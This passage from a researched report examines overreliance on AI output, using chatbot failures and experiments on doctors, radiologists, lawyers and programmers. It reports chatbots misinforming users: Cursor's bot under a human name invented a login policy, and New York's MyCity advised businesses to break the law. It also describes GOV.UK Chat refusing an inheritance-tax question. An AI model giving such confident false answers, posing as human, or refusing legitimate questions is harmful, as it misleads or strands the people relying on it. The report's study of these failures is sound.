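Steven Schwartz and Jake Moffatt each accepted a false answer that they could have caught by checking. Moffatt's check would have been much easier, since he only had to click a link in the same reply. Yet the judge in *Mata* penalized Schwartz, while Rivers awarded Moffatt compensation.

Their roles explain most of the difference. Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, but customers have no such duty to an airline. Moffatt also asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's own refunds, while Schwartz asked a general chatbot about the decisions of courts that did not run it. Even if Moffatt had read both pages, he would have known only that one of them was wrong.

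If we extend Passi and Vorvoreanu's definition of overreliance to a scripted chatbot, Moffatt over-relied on this one by accepting its wrong answer, yet the tribunal found the reliance reasonable. The two judgments are compatible because the definition covers any error a user accepts, including one the user should not have had to catch.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice that deployers should tell users to evaluate output critically, because that advice gives customers the job that Rivers said they should not have to do. The ruling fits better with OpenAI's broader point that protection against overreliance depends heavily on deployers. An airline knows its own refund policy and can test a chatbot against it once, before thousands of customers ask.

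Customers also lack a safeguard that exists in court, where an opposing lawyer has a reason to look for invented cases. Air Canada's error came to light only because Moffatt asked for the money, and the ruling on the $880 claim took 15 months. Most people would give up sooner over a smaller sum, so the number of rulings is a poor guide to the number of wrong answers.

### Cursor's support bot, April 2025

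Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by the American company Anysphere. In April 2025, some of its users were logged out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that when they contacted support, "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy. One email, which eWeek quotes from a deleted Reddit post, described one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

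Sam was an AI bot, and the policy did not exist. Users shared the answer on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and some reportedly canceled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, then apologized on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

Unlike *Moffatt*, the Cursor case is a documented hallucination by a generative system. The false policy was plausible because it explained something that was really happening, and because software companies often limit the number of devices a customer can use. Cursor's customers were mostly programmers, who know more about AI than most people, but they could not use that knowledge to work out the company's login policy. They also had less reason for suspicion because the email was signed with a human name. OpenAI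 had advised deployers in 2023 not to suggest that a system is human.

The harm is less well documented than the error. Goldman describes a wave of cancellations but gives no number, and Cursor did not respond to a request for comment. Customers discovered the mistake within days, probably because many had the same problem at once and could compare replies, which someone with an unusual question could not have done.

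### New York City's MyCity chatbot, 2023–2026

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand its rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services. On March 29, 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recalls that the chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and businesses could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020. The chatbot also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers.

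According to Quartz, the chatbot cited the city's own information on payroll and tip reporting to support its false answer about tips. This resembles a brief that cites a real case for something the court never decided. A link to an official page makes an answer look reliable, and readers have to open the page to see that it doesn't support the answer.

New York City's chatbot kept making errors after the first reports. When Offenhartz tested it in early April for *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024), it falsely suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that when a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord failed to make repairs, the chatbot answered with a resounding "no". A lawyer could see that this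 was wrong, but the chatbot was intended for shop owners and small landlords, who were asking because they didn't know the law.

The city had already warned users that the chatbot could "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased" information. It responded by strengthening the disclaimer, improving some answers and, apparently, limiting the questions the chatbot would accept. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but argued that new technology improves when its faults are found in public. A city spokesperson told Quartz that the chatbot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". That may be true, but without an error rate it is impossible to tell how many others got false ones.

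In January 2026, the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and included it in planned budget cuts. The city took it down by February 4, more than 22 months after the first report. Building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000. The journalists showed that following the chatbot's advice would break the law, but they did not identify a business that had followed it, so the case is much stronger evidence of false output than of overreliance.

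### GOV.UK Chat, May 2026

The British government took much longer to test its own chatbot. The Government Digital Service built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and opened the service to all users of its app in May 2026. The current version runs on Anthropic's Claude models.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation, with official guidance as its only source. One filter blocks unsuitable questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. The team had specialists review conversations and brought in outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, to try to make the system fail.

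The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British organization that helps people on low incomes with tax, tried the chatbot that same month. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises some answers, including a full and correct reply on whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the group asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, the chatbot answered that no tax would be due. British law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a large sum.

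The chatbot also gave a misleading answer when the group asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension had to pay back their winter fuel payment, a state benefit for heating costs. It began with a confident "No", but the correct answer depends on total income. A person with that pension and more than £2,000 of other taxable income would be over the £35,000 limit. The chatbot added that the user should check this, but the group worried that people would stop reading after the first line. Dan Neidle, a British tax expert, also found misleading answers on tax, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

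These errors are a good test of OpenAI's 2023 warnings because the service had most of the protections that MyCity lacked. They also resemble the errors lawyers now encounter in research products that draw on real documents. In both cases, the answer has an official source but leaves out a condition that changes the result. Nobody has documented a taxpayer who lost money by following the chatbot, but a person who did might not find out until a tax bill arrived months later.

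LITRG tells readers that they are still responsible for following the tax rules, whatever the chatbot says. That leaves them in a worse position than Moffatt, who recovered most of the money. The group also advises users to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers. Moffatt's screenshot allowed the tribunal to quote the chatbot's exact advice.

Stricter filters can also leave people without an answer. When Flanagan, a writer for the British consumer group Which?, asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the chatbot refused to answer. On the third attempt, it explained that its response might have been unclear or misleading. Refusing is safer than guessing, but some people who still need an answer will turn to a general chatbot that has fewer checks.

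### How often are these systems wrong?

Private companies rarely publish error rates for their support chatbots, so the most useful figures come from governments. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Specialists and automated tools scored the answers. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, and many of the failures were incomplete rather than false. The report also says the chatbot did better on government questions than popular consumer assistants.

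Users had asked about two questions each by the May launch. At a rate of one poor answer in ten, about one in five people who ask two questions will get at least one, if errors are independent. LITRG's tests, which used far fewer questions, suggested that accuracy was lower on tax.

The same British team reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages probably come from the 45 survey responses mentioned in its description of the app study, since 33 and 29 out of 45 round to 73% and 64%. With a sample that small, the true share who found it useful could easily be ten points higher or lower. Ratings of usefulness are also a weak measure of accuracy, because people who believe a false answer will find it useful until they learn it is false.

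To judge a chatbot's error rate, we also need to know how often people make mistakes in the same job. Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, provided an unusually direct comparison in October 2025. Between February and May, her office phoned the Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax collector, with general questions. It also put six questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, and to other public AI tools. The table compares the results with the British figures and the Canadian agency's own test of a newer version of Charlie.

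| Service | Accurate answers | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat, earliest benchmark | 76% | Its own team |
| GOV.UK Chat, March 2026 | 90% | Its own team |
| Canadian tax agents, personal tax | 17% | Auditor general |
| Canadian tax agents, business tax and benefits | 54% | Auditor general |
| Charlie, scripted version | 2 of 6 | Auditor general |
| Other public AI tools | 5 of 6 | Auditor general |
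| Charlie, generative version, before release | about 90% | The tax agency |

The figures for human agents come from Global News (2025), and the chatbot results come from the audit passage quoted in Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). The questions and scoring differed between countries, so the rows don't form a ranking. Six questions are also too few to estimate any chatbot's accuracy reliably.

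Even so, the agents did poorly enough that a customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot might well have got one from a person too. Hogan told a parliamentary committee that Charlie's score of one in three was better than callers could expect on general questions, according to openparliament.ca. That is true of personal tax but not of business tax and benefits.

The version of Charlie that Hogan tested gave answers from prepared scripts (CFJC Today, 2025), so its failures were not hallucinations. If Air Canada's spokesperson was right, the airline's chatbot was also an older kind of software. Both cases suggest that using scripts instead of a language model prevents invented answers but not outdated or incomplete ones. The Canada Revenue Agency switched Charlie to generative AI in November 2025. Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate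 Answers* notes that the new version's score of about 90% came from tests before release and that its accuracy with real taxpayers remained unverified.

On this evidence, a carefully tested generative system can answer most routine questions well, and probably better than some call centers. The public failures at Cursor and MyCity show what can go wrong but not how often, because journalists and angry customers report the bad answers, not the ordinary good ones. But a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, while a badly informed human agent misleads only the callers they speak to.

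From January 1, 2027, California will require businesses with more than $500 million in revenue to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or schedule a callback, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Fines can reach $5,000 per violation. The rule should help people like Cursor's customers, whose problem needed someone to investigate it, but it will do less for those who believe a wrong answer and see no reason to ask for a person.

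## Do trained professionals miss AI errors?

Doctors and lawyers are trained to judge a suggested diagnosis or a draft memo, while a taxpayer usually can't judge a government chatbot's answer about capital gains. That training ought to make professionals the best safeguard against a model's mistakes. Court records are a poor test of whether it does, because they contain only the errors that someone caught, and nobody records how many false answers lawyers rejected. Researchers can count both the errors professionals catch and the ones they miss if they decide in advance which answers will be wrong.

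### How a planted-error experiment works

In a planted-error experiment, researchers choose cases with a known answer, such as scans with a confirmed diagnosis, and attach AI advice to each one, some of it deliberately wrong. They then count how often participants follow the wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee radiologists, scored an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion.

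That way of scoring overstates the problem a little, because some people would have reached the same wrong answer alone. A complete experiment therefore needs to measure accuracy without AI, with correct advice and with wrong advice. The drop from unaided accuracy to accuracy with wrong advice is the harm done by following the AI. Several of the best-known studies have no unaided group and compare only correct with wrong advice, so their results can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

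*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, and incorrect support pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. (The tenfold figure probably refers to odds. Nobody who is already right more than a tenth of the time can become ten times as likely to be right.)

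Most experiments on AI at work instead compare the average quality or speed of work between a group with an AI tool and a group without one. A good average can hide a complete failure to catch errors. If an assistant is right in 19 cases out of 20, people who accept everything it suggests will score 95%, well above an unaided group that scores 80%, even though they caught none of the assistant's mistakes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants completed 12.2% more tasks on average with AI. That figure measures output and doesn't show what the consultants did when the AI was wrong.

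### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

The most direct test of OpenAI's warning among professionals is a randomized trial from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025). It ran from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

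Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half the doctors got the recommendations as the model wrote them, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from then marked the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

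The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The gap was slightly wider for the single most likely diagnosis, which the first group got right in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong answer, because the flawed group received sound advice on three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The flawed advice could not have misled doctors who never looked at it, so its effect on those who did was presumably even larger.

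The trial's main weakness is that every doctor had access to AI. The doctors with flawed advice may have done worse than they would have done alone, but without an unaided group, we can't tell how much of the gap in scores came from harm done by the flawed advice and how much from help they didn't get.

The trial also does not show that training is useless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. Still, the course did not prevent a substantial loss of accuracy. It lasted 20 hours, far more instruction than most ChatGPT users will ever get, and covered critical evaluation, which OpenAI had asked deployers to recommend to their users.

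### Does experience protect radiologists?

Comparable evidence from before the spread of language models comes mainly from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions, as Sánchez explains.

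The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category for those 40 images. The last column is the average over all 40, calculated from the other two columns.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | All 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
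| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones when the system's suggestion was wrong, but almost no better when it was correct. Even the most experienced misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the system when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

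This study also lacks an unaided group, so some of the gap between the columns is the benefit of correct suggestions. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes that comparison. Nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

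So experience gave full protection in one study and partial protection in the other. Each group in the aneurysm study contributed only 30 readings of the misleading scans, which is too few to rule out a modest effect on experts. The form of the advice may also matter, because a specialist can inspect and dismiss a marked spot on a scan, while a suggested category gives them nothing specific to inspect. Sánchez similarly argues that checking a language model's suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, so a doctor can't easily tell when to accept it. This hypothesis is plausible, but no trial in the review tested it.

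Professionals can also miss something because the AI didn't flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulations had made the same mistake. The eye-tracking study was small and included many more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. But unlike the mammography experiment, it compared the same readers with and without help, and all of them did this work professionally.

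Omissions are common in text as well. GOV.UK Chat's answer on winter fuel payments is one example. A reader given an answer that looks complete has less reason to look for the missing exception than someone who starts without an answer.

These results support OpenAI's claim that people without expertise have trouble spotting errors, but they don't support the inference that experts are safe. The problem also may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is ordinary deference to apparent expertise. Such deference also best explains why Peter LoDuca signed Steven Schwartz's brief in *Mata*.

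Neither the mammography experiment nor the ChatGPT trial tests OpenAI's claim that users check less as their trust grows. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust with ten correct suggestions, but had no comparison group without them. A proper test would compare how often groups using systems with different error rates accepted the same wrong answer. It would also need many cases so that errors could be rare. Planted errors made up 30% of the suggestions in the mammography experiment and half of those in the flawed group of the ChatGPT trial, whereas OpenAI was concerned about people who have learned to expect very few.

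### When does following the AI do more harm than good?

A tool that misleads people can still make them more accurate on average. Whether it does depends on how often it is right. Let *c* be the share of suggestions that are correct, *R* people's accuracy when the suggestion is correct, and *W* their accuracy when it is wrong. Their average accuracy with the tool is then

*c* × *R* + (1 − *c*) × *W*.

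If *U* is their accuracy without it, the tool does net harm whenever *c* is less than (*U* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

In the mammography experiment, 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct, so *c* was 70%. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the images correctly overall (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8). The supposed AI therefore made them worse if they would have rated more than 62% correctly alone. For very experienced radiologists, the threshold was 71%. The experiment did not measure unaided accuracy, *U*, so the net effect is unknown.

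Suppose that *U* is 70% for everyone. Inexperienced radiologists would then need a system that is right at least 84% of the time before it helped them:

(70 − 19.8) / (79.7 − 19.8) = 0.84.

Very experienced radiologists would break even with a system that is right only 67% of the time, because they catch more of its mistakes. In practice, they would probably also be more accurate unaided, so they would need a better system. If they were right 75% of the time unaided, they would break even with a system that is right about 80% of the time.

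If the system were right 95% of the time, inexperienced radiologists would average almost 77%, about seven points better than without it, even though they would still give the wrong category for four out of five of the images it got wrong. If greater trust led them to miss every error, their average would fall only to about 76%. In this example, growing trust could not cancel the benefit of a more accurate system, because the system would make so few errors.

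The calculation treats all errors alike, but in medicine a missed cancer usually does far more damage than an unnecessary follow-up scan. A system that raised average accuracy could still do net harm if the errors people accepted from it were the more harmful ones.

### Professionals who ignore correct advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by trusting a model too little. A trial of 50 American doctors, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, seems to show this. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 were fully qualified attending physicians and 24 were residents, who are still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional references, and the other half had only the references.

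GPT-4 made almost no difference to the doctors' performance. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of two points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8. Time per case was also similar, at 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without. But GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on the same cases.

The doctors may have seen the right answers and rejected them, but Goh and colleagues did not measure this. Sánchez notes that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impression, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. Only the last two count as under-reliance, because a doctor who gets a vague reply to a vague question has not ignored good advice.

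The small average difference also can't show that GPT-4 neither helped nor misled doctors. Its correct suggestions could have helped some while its errors misled others, leaving the average almost unchanged. For the same reason, a large average benefit can't prove that people catch the AI's mistakes.

Sánchez found no other randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that met the review's criteria. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later one, in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' handling of patient care. It also suggests the benefit may be greater when doctors have training in AI or a workflow designed for using it. Training might therefore help doctors use correct advice even if, as in Pakistan, it doesn't fully protect them from wrong advice.

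The evidence of benefit is much stronger for AI that looks for specific things in images. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had begun to overlook cancers that the AI did not flag, more cancers would tend to surface between screening rounds. The rate of cancers surfacing between rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so there was no sign of an increase.

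MASAI's results are compatible with the eye-tracking study. Radiologists may well miss more of the cancers that AI misses, but a good system misses few and finds many that people would have overlooked. MASAI, a Swedish trial, measured the combined result in real patients, which is what a hospital most needs to know. It provides little evidence about chatbots, though, because they can write persuasive explanations of their errors, while a screening system only marks suspicious areas.

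The evidence of benefits comes from large trials, while the evidence of harms comes from small or weakly designed studies. Sánchez cautions that this difference exists partly because researchers usually design trials to detect benefits.

### What the trials on law students measured

Experiments with law students have mostly measured the average benefit of using AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz report what they describe as the first randomized trial of AI's effect on human legal analysis. Students completed realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and the researchers graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

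A second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), tested two newer kinds of tool. OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem at length before it answers, and Vincent AI is a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The participants, 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, each completed six assignments, such as writing a client email or analyzing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Michigan Law, 2025).

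The students did better work with AI on four of the six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), which summarizes the study's later journal version, reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the assignments.

The number of hallucinations in the finished work is the result most relevant to OpenAI's warnings. Students handed in about as many hallucinations with Vincent as without AI. With o1-preview they handed in more, even though their legal analysis improved. An invented fact in a finished memo is one that the student did not remove, so the o1-preview result is direct evidence that upper-level law students let some errors through.

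The number of false statements in the memos doesn't show what share the students missed, because we would also need to know how many the model gave them. Five in the memos would mean the students were careful if o1-preview had produced 100, but that they hardly checked if it had produced six. Vincent's good result is also ambiguous, since either accurate software or attentive students could explain it. A study that planted a known number of errors in the material each student received would distinguish these possibilities.

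Students are also an imperfect substitute for lawyers. They know less law, which should make errors harder for them to spot, but they lack a practicing lawyer's heavy caseload and settled habits. In the mammography experiment, experience helped people resist wrong suggestions that were in front of them. Experience did little for Schwartz, who cited cases he had not read in full. An experiment that shows participants the evidence and asks for a judgment can't capture that kind of failure.

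### Losing a skill: the colonoscopy studies

OpenAI's warning about skills covers both losing a skill and never acquiring one. To study loss, researchers must measure experienced workers before they start using AI and again when they later work without it. To study learning, they need beginners.

The best-known study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. It is not a language model. The centers then did some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date.

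Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. According to Zhou's (2025) summary and critique of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

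The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the striking drop of six percentage points in three months. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an unaided examination. He also notes that the paper does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. A busier clinic with shorter examinations could produce the same drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

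Not all the known differences between the patient groups weaken the result. The later group contained more men (45%, up from 38%), and doctors in this study found adenomas more often in men, so that change should have raised the detection rate. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss of skill seems to have affected detection of the less dangerous growths.

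A Norwegian study published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimeters or more.

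| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but this remaining gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did only a few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors, who most closely match those in Poland, did about equally well throughout.

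The Norwegian study planned its phases in advance and tracked the same doctors for longer, so it deserves at least as much weight as the Polish one. It was not randomized either, since everyone went through the phases in the same order. Both studies' results are consistent with exposure to AI cutting the odds of finding an adenoma by about 15% or 20%. In Poland, the estimate was a 31% cut, with a confidence interval from 11% to 47%. For the experienced doctors in Norway, it was a 7% cut, with an interval from a 24% cut to a 12% increase.

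The two teams also counted different things. Sánchez describes a trial in which this type of software mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than a centimeter, many of them 5 millimeters or less. If doctors come to rely on the software to find the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would miss much of the change. Experienced doctors in Norway also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills through AI is therefore suggestive at best, and it concerns a type of AI that OpenAI's warning did not cover.

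### Never acquiring a skill: programmers and students

Some of the randomized evidence on learning supports OpenAI's warnings. In a study Anthropic published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

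The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not, according to Anthropic. Those averages are 17 percentage points apart, but the gap given in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores differed most on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. The people without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them to debug.

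This links the warnings about skills and missed errors. A programmer who lets a model write the code learns less about how that code can go wrong, and so judges the model's next answer less well. The experiment did not test this directly, since the quiz contained no AI-written errors for participants to accept or reject. Participants also took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it measured what they failed to learn that day rather than over a career. They were told to work as fast as possible on the tasks, which gave them little reason to study the assistant's answers.

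Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
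| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI. The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the assistant whether their code was right, much as Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

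*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite overall effect in an experiment with 211 students. Students who could use AI while learning later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. That gain is about a quarter of what the learning session itself added, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but excluding the rule-breakers still gives gains of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them, so cheating doesn't explain the whole gain.

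*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, helps reconcile these findings. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the gains were concentrated among students who had the assistant explain concepts. Those who used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had the assistant. The review also covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate performance but reduced their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was greatest among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The pattern is consistent, but because people in both cases chose how to use the AI, it does not yet prove that asking for answers instead of explanations caused the worse results.

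Another trial on law students had similar results. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz said that students who used AI early on to bring together legal materials did better later, even without it. This surprised the researchers. The interview also covers the risks of using AI to revise legal analysis.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who wrote programs with ChatGPT and 26 who worked without it. The ChatGPT group finished one task in about half the time. Right after the session, 85% of the students who had worked without ChatGPT could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users. At a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line at all, compared with only one student in the other group. People who can't remember what they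 submitted will find it hard to explain or defend, as several lawyers did when judges asked about their briefs.

Experiments that last an hour or a week can't show what happens over years, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for signs in their practice records that AI was doing the work for them. Ordinary users with stronger signs of this improved more slowly, but users who had qualified for major contests that prohibit AI did not show the same pattern. Selection probably explains the difference, because people who let AI replace their practice would not acquire the skill they need to qualify, so those who qualify would mostly be people who used it to practice better. The study is observational, and people who were already losing interest in improving may have turned to AI more often.

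## Do warnings and hedges make people check?

Doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Most chatbot users get far less preparation, often just a one-line notice and an occasional "I'm not sure". In 2023, OpenAI named documentation and hedging as its existing defenses against overreliance, but also reported early signs that hedging might increase it. Researchers have since tested both defenses.

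A warning can fail at several points. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this research, distinguishes skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies in the review measure reliance, but few directly measure skepticism or verification, so most can show that a warning failed but not why.

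### What the notices tell people

ChatGPT has carried a warning since its early days as a "free research preview". The start-up screen, reproduced in *Appendix 2*, a collection of disclaimers, told users that the system "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information" and was not intended to give advice. A later, shorter notice reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Other chatbots adopted similar wording, such as Hugging Chat's "Generated content may be inaccurate or false", displayed in February 2024. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, an entry in a collection of design examples, presents this notice as good practice but cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire, so developers should test them on their own users.

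These notices apply equally to every answer, so they can help only people who don't already know that chatbots make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time.

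That figure is probably too high, because people overstate how much they check. In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants reported using the sources linked in an AI answer about two-thirds of the time, but the software recorded a click only about a third of the time. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

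Some people told Kelley and colleagues that they didn't check because they used AI only for unimportant tasks, and others said checking would waste the time they were trying to save. A few said they checked at first but checked less as they came to trust the tool, as OpenAI had predicted. Another 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which doesn't catch convincing errors.

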